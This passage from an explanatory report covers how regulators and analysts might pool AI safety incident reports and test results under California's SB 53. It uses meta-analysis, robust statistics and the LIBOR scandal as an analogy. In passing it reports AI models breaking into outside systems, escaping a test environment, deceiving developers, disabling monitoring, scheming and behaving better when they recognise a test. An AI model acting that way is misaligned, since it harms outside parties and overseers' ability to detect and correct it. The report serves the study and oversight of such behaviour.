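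California's compulsory pool might therefore contain no incidents from a year in which three companies admitted that their models had broken into outside systems. An empty pool could also mean that companies aren't complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

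Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition is circular. A company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a greater danger, until someone has investigated, yet the report is meant to prompt that investigation. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that expose failures of safety or security. Regulators could refine the list and demand details, such as how secure the test environment was, what prompts the models received, which safeguards were off, and how long the company took to notice. Much of this concerns the test setup, which California doesn't require reports to mention.

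### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

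That wording would cover the Hugging Face breach. It would probably not cover another incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. It also would not cover a model that deceived its developer without affecting anyone else, though SB 53's existing definition might.

The request doesn't seem to have changed the law so far. It came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still listed making sure that companies report enough about serious incidents as a future task for California.

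### What an anonymised total hides

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent report begins a year later. Removing names and combining the incidents into a total protects companies, but it also removes much of the information readers need to interpret that total.

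One missing measure is exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. Suppose companies A and B both report every incident and halve their incident rates in a year, while A runs its models less and B runs its models much more.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's runs, millions | 3 | 1 |
| A's incidents per million runs | 2 | 1 |
| B's runs, millions | 1 | 5 |
| B's incidents per million runs | 8 | 4 |
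| Total incidents | 14 | 21 |
| Incidents per million runs, combined | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that things had become 50 per cent worse. Publishing the total number of runs would help, but the combined rate would be unchanged, because more of the runs now come from the company with the higher rate. Only figures for each company would show that both had improved.

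The reader can't adjust for setup either. Ten incidents in tests with safeguards off mean something different from ten among paying customers, and the law doesn't require the report to separate them. The reader also can't see who contributed. If the total is ten, five companies may have reported two each, or one diligent company may have reported all ten while the others reported nothing. The office can tell these cases apart because it receives the reports with names attached, but it has only the four required items for each incident, which don't include the number of runs.

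Anonymity may fail anyway because there are so few developers. According to LawAI, the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53 in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. If only two developers contributed, each could work out the other's count from the total. The number of developers above the threshold has probably grown but will likely stay small, and New York will publish a list of the large ones. Even a brief description of an incident could then identify the company if the incident had already been in the news. To prevent this, the office would have to remove more detail, which would make the report less useful to everyone else.

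The state could publish somewhat more without naming any company. It could give separate totals for each kind of incident and for internal and external use, and say how many companies had reported at least one. It could also ask each company for its number of runs, calculate each company's incident rate, and publish the median. With only three or four contributors, though, even these figures might identify a company.

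### Would companies look less hard?

The main objection to compulsory reporting is that a developer can reduce what it has to report by monitoring and assessing its models less. Under SB 53, the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it, and the summaries on internal use need only cover "any assessment" the developer makes.

A reporting duty can increase or reduce the number of incidents reported to a pool, depending on how companies respond. The company in the earlier example has 30 true incidents, detects half of them and voluntarily reports 60 per cent of those, so nine reach the pool. If the law makes it report everything it detects, the pool receives 15. But if the company also weakens its monitoring until it detects only a quarter of its incidents, the pool receives seven or eight, fewer than before. The company would also fix fewer problems,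 because it would know about fewer. In this example, the law increases the number of reports only if the company still detects more than 30 per cent of its incidents.

Companies have other reasons to keep monitoring their models. They need to know when their models misbehave to build products that work, and a victim may discover an incident first. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. A company that had chosen not to monitor would have been badly embarrassed. But outsiders are unlikely to notice a model that quietly disables its developer's monitoring, so the temptation not to monitor is strongest for incidents that only the developer could detect.

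Arnold and Llerena reply that the law can set minimum requirements for risk assessments. If every developer must run certain tests, none can avoid bad results by skipping them. SB 53 does this only weakly, because large developers write their own frameworks. Each must publish one that covers how it assesses risks from internal use, and can face a penalty for not following it.

Minimum requirements would more reliably stop companies from skipping tests than from running them badly. A company could run the required test with clumsy prompts or allow only one attempt per question, so the rules would have to specify the setup. They would also have to require companies to search old records. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by reviewing transcripts of tests it had already run, which a rule requiring only more testing wouldn't have led it to do.

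Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports, which METR and others have argued would reduce the incentive to rush assessments before a release. Periodic reports would also help a pool. When only an incident triggers a report, a company that stays silent has made no claim about whether it found one. If it had to file every quarter, it would have to state that it had found no incidents, and could face a penalty if it knew that to be false. A useful report would also give the number of runs, the share of them that the company had monitored, and how it had searched them, so that readers could distinguish a company that found nothing after checking 1 per cent of its runs from one that found nothing after checking them all.

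## The case for statistical correction: averaging results from different test setups

Even if every developer reported every result, analysts would still have to combine figures from tests with different prompts, tools and graders. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine drug trials that differ in their patients, doses and follow-up times. They estimate how much the drug's true effect varies between trials, account for that variation when calculating the average, and report both. Supporters of statistical correction would treat AI developers' reports the same way.

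Statistical correction needs no new law and no access to anyone's models. A pool of about seven developers is also not unusually small by medical standards. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* (von Hippel, 2015) notes that, by one count, half the analyses in the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews, combine seven studies or fewer. But the correction is limited by how well the analyst understands the test setup's effect on results.

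### How much the setup changes a score

The simplest way to test a model is to send it a question and grade the answer. In products, a model often works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, prompts it to check its work, or splits a task among several copies of it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds change safety scores. Six models answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Gringras registered the plan in advance and analysed 60,112 responses.

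When the models answered directly, 75.9 per cent of responses were safe. A scaffold with simple tools and one with a critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. The third scaffold, map-reduce, breaks a question into smaller ones, gives each to a separate copy of the model, and then combines the answers. It lowered the safe share by 7.3 points. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the copies rarely saw the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the drop, and the fifth recovered nothing. Much of the apparent loss of safety may therefore have come from how the scaffold passed on the questions.

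The format of a question had a large effect too. Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Test | Multiple choice, % | Open-ended, % |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| Avoiding bias | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4 | 76.2 |

GPT-5.2 did best on sycophancy when the test was multiple-choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best when it was open-ended, so a regulator's choice of format would decide which model looked safer. Grading may explain part of the difference, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The choice of grader can matter a great deal, because a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings if Gringras had used one.

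A bigger problem for statistical correction is that the same scaffold moved different models' scores in opposite directions. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Across all models, scores rose by an average of 0.4 points. An analyst who subtracted that average from every map-reduce score would still be wrong by about 17 points for Opus and 18 for Llama 4.

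These tests don't cover the most dangerous behaviour, such as sabotage or help with weapons. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus, one of the models under test, although map-reduce still lowered scores by 5.6 points when Opus was excluded. Some evidence suggests that setup also matters for more dangerous behaviour. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cite an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59 per cent to 3 per cent.

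### Do different tests rank models the same way?

Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four tests of AI agents. AgentHarm measures how often a model carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often a model follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures how often a model breaks rules to meet a performance target.

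To see whether the tests ranked the models in a similar order, they used a statistic called Kendall's *W*. Suppose *m* tests each rank *n* models. The analyst adds up each model's ranks, then adds up the squared distances of these totals from their average to get *S*. Without ties,

*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

If every test ranks the models in the same order, the totals are as far apart as possible and *W* is 1. If good and bad ranks cancel out so that every model has the same total, *W* is 0. Four random rankings would give about 0.25 on average, because some models would do well on several tests by luck.

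For the 11 models with complete results, *W* was 0.10. Random rankings would agree at least that well about 94 per cent of the time. Grok 4.20 scored worst on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best on ODCV-Bench, but every AgentDojo attack against it succeeded.

The tests measure different risks, so the low *W* doesn't show that they are unreliable. A model can refuse to help criminals and still be easy to trick. InjecAgent also contributed little to the comparison, since ten of the 12 models scored zero on it. Those ten models fell for between 50 and 100 per cent of AgentDojo's attacks, even though both tests concern prompt injection. Within AgentDojo, however, the rankings agreed closely across four simulated workplaces. An analyst can therefore reasonably combine results from versions of one test, but an average across different tests may not measure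 anything in particular.

### The random-effects model

Suppose several developers have run the same test with moderately different setups. The usual medical method is a random-effects model, which lets each study have its own true value, drawn from a common distribution. For developer *i*, it describes the reported rate as

*y*ᵢ = *μ* + *δ*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *μ* is the average across developers, *δ*ᵢ is how far developer *i*'s long-run result lies from that average, and *e*ᵢ is the error due to chance. Analysts usually assume that the *δ*ᵢ follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance *τ*². This variance measures heterogeneity, the real differences between results beyond what chance would produce.

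The sum *μ* + *δ*ᵢ combines the true rate, the setup effect and shading (*θ*, *u* and *b* in the earlier equation). The method can therefore estimate how much developers' results differ, but not whether they differ because of their models, their tests or their honesty.

The invented pool in which F and G understate their results illustrates the calculation. The seven reported rates are 12, 10, 11, 9, 13, 3 and 2 per cent. A rate of 11 per cent measured over 400 runs has a sampling variance *v* of 2.45 squared percentage points (11 × 89 ÷ 400), and for simplicity the calculation uses that value for every report.

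1. **Average.** The analyst weights each report by 1/*v*ᵢ, so that larger tests count for more. Here the weights are equal and the average is 8.6 per cent.
2. **Cochran's *Q*.** This adds up the squared distances from the average, each divided by its sampling variance: *Q* = Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²/*v*ᵢ. With *K* reports that differ only by chance, *Q* would average about *K* − 1, which is 6. Here it is 113.7 ÷ 2.45, or about 46.
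3. **Between-developer variance.** The reports have a variance of 113.7 ÷ 6, or 18.95. Chance accounts for 2.45 of this, which leaves 16.5 for *τ*². Its square root, *τ*, is about 4.1 percentage points.
4. ***I*².** This is the share of the variance that chance doesn't explain: (*Q* − (*K* − 1))/*Q*, or zero if that is negative. Here it is 87 per cent.
5. **Prediction interval.** This is the range in which the true result of a new, comparable contributor is expected to fall. It is *μ̂* ± *t*√(*τ*² + SE²), where *μ̂* is the estimated average and SE is its standard error (1.65 here). The multiplier *t* is 2.57 for seven reports and a 95 per cent interval. The result is −2.7 to 19.8 per cent.

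When tests differ in size, step 3 uses a slightly longer formula, and the analyst then recalculates the average with weights of 1/(*v*ᵢ + *τ*²). This makes the weights much more equal, because a precise result for one developer is weak evidence about the others when they really differ. If one developer ran 4,000 tests and another 400, the first would have ten times the weight in step 1, but only 13 per cent more after the recalculation with a *τ*² of 16.5. But a small, selectively reported test then counts almost as much as a large, careful one. BCcampus' *Results of the meta-analysis*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives a similar warning about medical trials and adds that "statistical analysis cannot fix poor data".

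### Reading the result

A rate can't be below zero, so analysts usually work with the logarithm of the odds and convert back at the end, which here gives an interval of about 2 to 25 per cent. Either way, the interval is more than 20 points wide. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of research on shortness of breath, did not pool any results whose prediction interval was wider than ten points. By that rule, an analyst would not publish the 8.6 per cent average.

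The prediction interval can also change what an average means in practice. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine. On average, it lowered depression scores by 3.6 points more than a placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.0. The prediction interval from one method ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.9 points worse, so the drug probably helped on average but might not help the next group of patients.

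*I*² is harder to interpret than *τ* because it depends on how many times each developer ran the test. With the same *τ* of 4.1 points, *I*² would be about 40 per cent if each developer did 40 runs and 99 per cent if each did 4,000. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this effect in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* by artificially enlarging the trials in a medical analysis. AI tests are often cheap to repeat, so a pool of them could show an *I*² near 100 per cent even if developers differed by very little. *τ*, which is in percentage points, is the measure to publish.

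All these figures are unreliable with seven contributors. Von Hippel calculated that if seven studies differ only by chance, *I*² averages 12 per cent. If real differences account for 80 per cent of the variance, it averages only 52 per cent. The usual significance test, based on *Q*, is also weak. If *τ* were 1.6 points, as large as the chance variation in the invented pool, the test would miss the real differences about 61 per cent of the time.

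Prediction intervals also tend to cover fewer true results than their stated level. Mátrai and colleagues simulated pools of seven studies with substantial heterogeneity, and most methods' "95 per cent" intervals covered only 80 to 90 per cent of true results on average. One computer-intensive method averaged about 94 per cent, but only by producing many intervals that were too wide and a few that were far too narrow. An analyst can't tell whether the interval for a particular pool is too wide or too narrow.

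### Agreement is no evidence of honesty

The same calculation for all four versions of the invented pool, again with a sampling variance of 2.45, gives:

| Pool | Average, % | *Q* | *I*², % | *τ*, points | Prediction interval, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 11.0 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 to 12.5 |
| F and G shade | 8.6 | 46.4 | 87 | 4.1 | −2.7 to 19.8 |
| A, B, F and G shade | 6.1 | 54.2 | 89 | 4.4 | −6.1 to 18.4 |
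| All take three points off | 8.0 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 to 9.5 |

When two or four developers shade their results, the reader can at least tell from the method's output that something is wrong, and the interval is wide enough to include the true average of 11. But the statistics don't show who shaded their results or even how many did, and *I*² hardly changes between the two cases. An analyst might reduce the effect of the shaded results by using the median, but would still have to assume that most of the reports were honest.

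When every developer subtracts three points, the warning disappears. *I*² is zero, and the interval is narrow but excludes 11. *Q*, *I*² and *τ* depend only on the reports' distances from their average, so they can't detect a shift that all the reports share. Adding more developers who understate by the same amount would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Honest developers could produce the same row if their grader were lenient, or if their models behaved better when they recognised a test and this lowered every measured rate by three points. To detect such an error, someone has to compare the test results with evidence from outside the pool, such as how the models behave in ordinary use or how human experts grade the same answers.

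### Adjusting for differences in setup

An analyst who knows how the setups differ can try to correct for them. Meta-regression adds features of the setup to the random-effects model:

*y*ᵢ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Suppose *x*ᵢ is 1 if the developer tested its model with a safety filter on and 0 if it was off. Then *β*₁ estimates how much the filter changes the result, and *β*₀ estimates the average result without it. The analyst can subtract *β*₁ from the results of developers who used the filter, so that all the reports refer to the same conditions.

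Meta-regression needs far more data than a pool of frontier developers can supply. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) applied it to 126 configurations of AI agents that write software. The paper tested two explanations for differences in the agents' behavior, the software framework and the language model family, in separate regressions. If seven developers each submitted one report, even three yes-or-no features of the test setup would make eight possible combinations, more than the number of reports. With six features, the regression could fit all seven reports exactly, whatever their results, so the analyst would learn nothing from the fit.

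Shading can also appear in the regression as an effect of the setup. Suppose F and G are the only developers in the invented pool that leave the filter on, and the filter has no effect. The other five average 11 per cent, while F and G average 2.5, so the regression estimates that the filter lowers the rate by 8.5 points. No heterogeneity remains, so the explanation looks complete. If an honest newcomer then reports 10 per cent with its filter on, the analyst will wrongly adjust this to 18.5.

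Map-reduce had opposite effects on Opus and Llama 4, but a regression would usually assume that a feature has the same effect on every model, even if all the reports were honest. An analyst could estimate separate effects for each model, but would need several results from each.

A controlled comparison would better measure a setup's effect. Each developer could run the same few hundred questions in its own setup and in one the whole pool has agreed on. The difference in results would show how the developer's setup affects its model, without comparing it with other companies' models. The developer could still skew the results, but the analyst would no longer have to guess the setup's effect from seven unrelated tests.

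### Correcting for results that never arrive

The methods described so far assume that a result's chance of reaching the pool doesn't depend on what it shows. If developers leave out alarming results, as some drug companies have left out disappointing trials, the average will be too low. Statisticians have two main ways to look for such omissions.

One is a selection model, which describes both the results and the process that decides which of them people see. Let *f*(*y*) be the distribution of all results, including the unseen ones, and let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a developer reports a result of size *y*. The results in the pool then follow the distribution

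*g*(*y*) = *f*(*y*)*p*(*y*) / ∫*f*(*z*)*p*(*z*)d*z*

The analyst assumes a general shape for *f* and *p*, fits both to the reports, and uses the fitted *f* to estimate the average without selection. For example, if alarming results were half as likely as other results to reach the pool, each one that did would count twice.

The corrected average depends heavily on the assumption about *p*. In the pool where F and G shade their results, the plain average is 8.6 per cent. If the analyst assumes that developers report results above 5 per cent half as often as lower ones, the weighted average rises to 9.6 per cent. If the analyst assumes they report them a fifth as often, it rises to 10.4 per cent. The analyst can't tell from seven reports which assumption is right, since a shortage of high results could mean that developers hid them or that few models are dangerous. In this pool, no results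 are missing, but F and G altered theirs. The correction moves the average towards the true figure by luck, because a selection model treats reported results as accurate.

The other method is a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely around the average and large ones cluster near it, which makes a symmetrical funnel. If researchers tend to abandon small studies with unwelcome results, one side of the funnel will be thin. Egger's test measures how lopsided the funnel is.

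This works only if the studies vary in size and people are more likely to hide small ones. All seven developers in the invented pool did 400 runs, so their results would form a straight line instead of a funnel. There is also little reason to think that AI developers mainly hide small tests. A medical trial with thousands of patients is expensive and hard to conceal, but a developer can run a model 40,000 times and keep the results private. A lopsided funnel could also have an innocent cause, such as developers using simpler and easier setups for their larger tests.

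Medical researchers often don't run Egger's test for publication bias on a small pool of studies. *The Benefits to Bone Health in Children and Pre-School Children*, a review of exercise trials, skipped it because each of its analyses had fewer than ten studies. Pools of frontier AI test results would often be that small too. Having developers list their planned tests in advance would be more useful, because the analyst could then see which results were missing.

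### The details a result must carry

None of these methods works with a percentage alone. Without the number of runs, for instance, an analyst can't calculate the sampling variance, which every step of the random-effects model requires. Batzner and colleagues found that, on average across 31 reporting formats, only 30 per cent of records included a sample size. Only 23 per cent included the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The records of AI agent tests that Reuel and colleagues examined never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent.

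To pool results with any confidence, an analyst would need at least the following:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and active safeguards | One product name can cover several versions, and a filter can hide what the model would do without it |
| Exact version of the test and the questions chosen | Developers may have run different parts of the same test |
| Prompts, tools, scaffold, number of attempts and other settings | These determine the setup effect |
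| Number of runs, harmful results and excluded runs, with reasons | The counts give the sampling variance, and the exclusions may reveal that someone dropped awkward runs |
| Scoring rule, grader, and how often human checkers disagreed with it | Two graders can give different scores to the same answers |
| Who ran the test, and all the tests they planned | The analyst can look for conflicts of interest and missing results |
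| How often the model appeared to recognise the test | This may indicate a bias common to the whole pool |

Li and colleagues would also require developers to report how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would look safe. They want to know how realistic the test environment was, too, since an agent may do no harm only for lack of tools or skill.

Sometimes even a detailed summary isn't enough, and the analyst needs the model's actual answers. When Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests, they found that the official record of one model on a reasoning test contained only empty answers, each scored zero. Their own run produced real answers, with low but nonzero scores. Anyone who saw only the official score would have thought the model had tried and failed every question.

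Publishing every prompt and answer from tests that involve weapons or hacking would be dangerous. ISED suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public could receive a description of the test, while trusted bodies such as government institutes could receive the sensitive material under suitable controls. The body that runs a pool could then regrade a sample of the original answers instead of relying on each developer's count.

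## Robust aggregation: limiting the damage from bad reports

Robust statistics combines all the reports in a way that limits how far a few bad ones can move the answer. The analyst doesn't try to explain the bad reports or even identify them. This requires weaker assumptions than a selection model, which needs one about which results developers hide, or a regression, which needs one about how setups affect scores.

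The usual starting point is a model that the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964. It treats the pool as a mixture:

distribution of reports = (1 − *ε*)*F* + *εQ*

Here *F* is the distribution of honest reports and *ε* is the share of bad ones. The bad reports follow *Q*, which can be any distribution. They might be zeros, copies of a rival's figure, or the output of a broken grader. The analyst assumes only that *ε* is below some limit.

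In Huber's version, each report has a chance *ε* of being bad, so the number of bad reports varies. This matters in a small pool. If each of seven developers had an independent two-in-seven chance of misreporting, a majority would misreport about 11 per cent of the time. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes a version with a fixed maximum number of bad reports, such as two in seven, which is easier to reason about in a pool this small.

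### The median, the trimmed mean and the breakdown point

An ordinary average, or mean, doesn't protect against bad reports. In a pool of seven, a report that is 70 points too high raises the mean by ten. The median is the middle report when they are sorted by size, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the reports on either side are. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. The analyst drops the same number of reports from each end and averages the rest.

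For the four versions of the invented pool, the summaries are:

| Pool | Mean, % | Mean after dropping one from each end, % | Mean after dropping two from each end, % | Median, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11 |
| F and G shade | 8.6 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| A, B, F and G shade | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 3 |
| All take three points off | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |

When F and G understate their results, the mean falls by 2.4 points and the median by only one, to 10. The median would still be 10 if F and G had reported zero. But when four developers understate their results, the median drops to 3, well below the mean, because the middle report is now one of the understated ones. When all seven understate their results by three points, every summary is 8 and nothing looks odd.

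The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad reports that can move a summary to any value. In a pool of seven, one bad report can do this to the mean, two to the mean trimmed by one at each end, three to the mean trimmed by two at each end, and four to the median. In a large pool, the median's breakdown point is one half. No summary that treats all reports alike can do better, because a dishonest majority could pass itself off as an honest one.

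Below the breakdown point, the median is only guaranteed to lie within the range of the honest reports. If A joined F and G by reporting 3 per cent, the median would be 9, which is the lowest honest report (D's). If D's honest figure had been 4, the median would have been 4 too. The median is also less precise than the mean when everyone is honest. With seven reports drawn from a bell curve, its standard error is about a fifth larger.

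### When all the bad reports err in the same direction

According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), Huber's best-known result assumed that bad reports were as likely to be too high as too low. Such errors make an estimate less precise but don't bias it. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) points out that without this symmetry, Huber's model is poorly suited to estimating the centre of the honest reports. The assumption fails for the misreporting that matters most here, because developers who want their models to look safe would all submit reports that are too low.

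To find the size of the resulting error, suppose a share *ε* of developers report figures that are far too low, and let *m* be the pooled median.

1. By definition, half of all reports lie below *m*.
2. All the bad reports lie below *m*, and they make up a share *ε* of the pool.
3. Honest reports make up the other 1 − *ε*. If *F*(*m*) is the share of honest reports below *m*, they add (1 − *ε*)*F*(*m*).
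4. So *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*F*(*m*) = 1/2, which gives *F*(*m*) = (1/2 − *ε*)/(1 − *ε*).

With two bad reports in seven, *F*(*m*) is 0.30, so an analyst who takes the pooled median for the middle of the honest reports is reading their 30th percentile. In the invented pool, the honest reports left after F and G shade theirs are 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the pooled median is 10, the second lowest of these.

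How much this matters depends on how widely the honest reports are spread. The last two columns assume that these reports follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of either 1.4 (as in the invented pool) or 5 points.

| Share far too low | Percentile of honest reports at the pooled median | Error if spread is 1.4 points | Error if spread is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44th | 0.2 | 0.7 |
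| 20% | 38th | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Two in seven | 30th | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 17th | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Adding more contributors wouldn't help if the same share misreported. If 200 of 700 developers reported results that were too low, the median of all the reports would still be at the 30th percentile of the honest ones. A better formula wouldn't help much either, because *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that under Huber's model no method can improve on the median's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. An analyst who knew that exactly two in seven developers had reported too low could use the pool's 64th percentile instead of its 50th, but they can't learn that share from the reports.

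A small lie can lower the pooled median as much as a big one. Any figure below the median has the same effect as a zero, so a developer with a true rate of 12 per cent can report a plausible 9 with less risk of attracting attention.

### Methods from distributed machine learning

Computer scientists face a similar problem when many machines train one model together. Each machine, or worker, holds its own data, and some workers may be faulty or under hostile control. Researchers call a worker that may send anything "Byzantine". Training repeats a cycle:

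1. A central server sends the current model to every worker.
2. Each worker calculates, from its own data, how the model should change, and sends back that update.
3. The server combines the updates and changes the model.

An update is a long list of numbers. If the server averages the lists, one Byzantine worker can steer the model anywhere. A robust server might instead take a trimmed mean at each position in the lists, sometimes after blending each update with the ones most similar to it.

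*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) explains that robust aggregation methods need more than half of the workers to be honest and a limit on how much the honest workers' updates differ. Without that limit, the server can't tell an honest worker with unusual data from a hostile one, and no method can offer a guarantee.

Allouah and colleagues describe the differences with two numbers. *G* measures a basic spread among honest workers, and *B* measures how quickly the spread grows as their average update gets larger. If *f* of *n* workers are Byzantine, a method can work only if

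*f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²)

and even then its error is at least proportional to *fG*²/[*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*].

The limit on the share of bad workers falls from one half when *B* is zero to a third when *B* is 1, so a group of seven can tolerate two bad workers instead of three. With two bad workers in that group, the minimum error triples, from two-thirds of *G*² to twice *G*², both multiplied by the same constant.

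These formulas concern training, and a pool of safety results has no exact equivalent of *B*. But the argument behind the proof still applies, because the same messages can come from two different sets of honest workers, and the server has to choose one answer for both. If an analyst knows that at most two of seven developers misreported, and developers A to G report misbehaviour rates of 12, 10, 11, 9, 13, 3 and 2, there are at least two possible explanations. Perhaps F and G understated their rates, and the five honest reports average 11. Or F and G could have safer models while A and E overstated their rates, and the honest reports average 7. Any single answer is off by at least two points in one of these cases. The first explanation is more likely because developers rarely gain by looking dangerous, but that judgement depends on knowing their motives.

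Robust methods can also discard an honest report because its test was set up differently. Suppose six developers allow one attempt per question and report compliance rates of 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 per cent. The seventh developer's model also complies on 3 per cent of attempts, but its testers get 17 attempts per question, so it reports 40 per cent. The median is 3 per cent, and the mean without the highest and lowest values is 3.4 per cent. Both methods discount the most thorough test as if it were a mistake. They would also discount a truthful report from a developer whose model really was far more dangerous than the others.

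Losing one unusual value may not matter much for a financial average, but a safety pool exists partly to find such values. If all developers ran an agreed test setup in addition to their own, honest reports would differ less and robust methods would work better. Where that isn't possible, it is better to audit an extreme report than to discard it.

### LIBOR: a trimmed average that banks still moved

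The best-documented failure of a robust summary comes from banking. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an interest rate that lenders used to set payments on mortgages, other loans and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price). HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion relied on it.

Every working day, each bank on a LIBOR panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. The data company Thomson Reuters collected these estimates for the British Bankers' Association, the trade body that ran LIBOR. For US dollars, the panel had 16 banks for most of the period that regulators later examined. Thomson Reuters discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. It calculated Euribor, the euro equivalent, in a similar way, using estimates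 from at least 40 banks and discarding the top and bottom 15 per cent.

Trimming limits how far a false report can move the average, but doesn't stop it from moving. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, give an example from the seven banks that set the Australian dollar rate on 29 June 2012:

| | Submissions in order, % | Rate after dropping one from each end, % |
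|---|---|---|
| Actual | 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02, 4.03 | 4.004 |
| Lowest bank reports 4.03 instead | 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02, 4.03, 4.03 | 4.012 |

In both cases Thomson Reuters would have discarded the lowest bank's figure. But by moving from the bottom of the list to the top, that bank pushes 3.99 out of the calculation and brings a 4.03 into it, which raises the rate by 0.8 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could gain or lose €68 million from a change of one basis point.

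The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) on Barclays quotes a trader who asked for a submission so low that "preferably we get kicked out" of the average. The Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, found that traders made at least 173 requests for particular dollar LIBOR submissions between January 2005 and May 2009. It compared 111 of these requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70 per cent of the submissions matched the request, 14 per cent did not, and the rest were unclear. Traders usually wanted the rate moved by only a basis point or two, and one submitter believed that Barclays could still have borrowed at the adjusted rates.

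Eisl and colleagues tested whether the median would have done better. They took about 1,900 days of real submissions from 2005 to 2012, changed each day's lowest one, two or three to match the highest, and measured how far the rate moved. The table gives the average movement in basis points.

| Rate and panel size | Banks colluding | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR, 7 or 8 banks | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
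| | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| US dollar LIBOR, 16 to 18 banks | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor, 37 banks or more | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The median was the best choice for every panel when only one bank manipulated its report. But when three banks colluded in the smallest panel, the Australian one with seven banks, the median moved the most and the plain mean moved the least. Three bad reports in seven is below the median's breakdown point, so the median stayed within the range of the honest reports, but it moved to the edge. A pool of frontier AI developers would be about the same size as the Australian panel.

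Barclays traders colluded with traders at other banks, making at least 63 requests to them, mostly about Euribor. One Barclays trader spent months lining up several banks to push Euribor down on a single day in March 2007, and afterwards told a contact that "the trick is you must not do this alone". Banks could also make the same error without colluding. An American regulator found that brokers at ICAP had given the market false information about yen borrowing rates for more than four years, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Charges ICAP Europe Limited with Manipulation of Yen LIBOR*. Any bank that relied on the brokers could have submitted a distorted rate in good faith.

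### Staying with the pack

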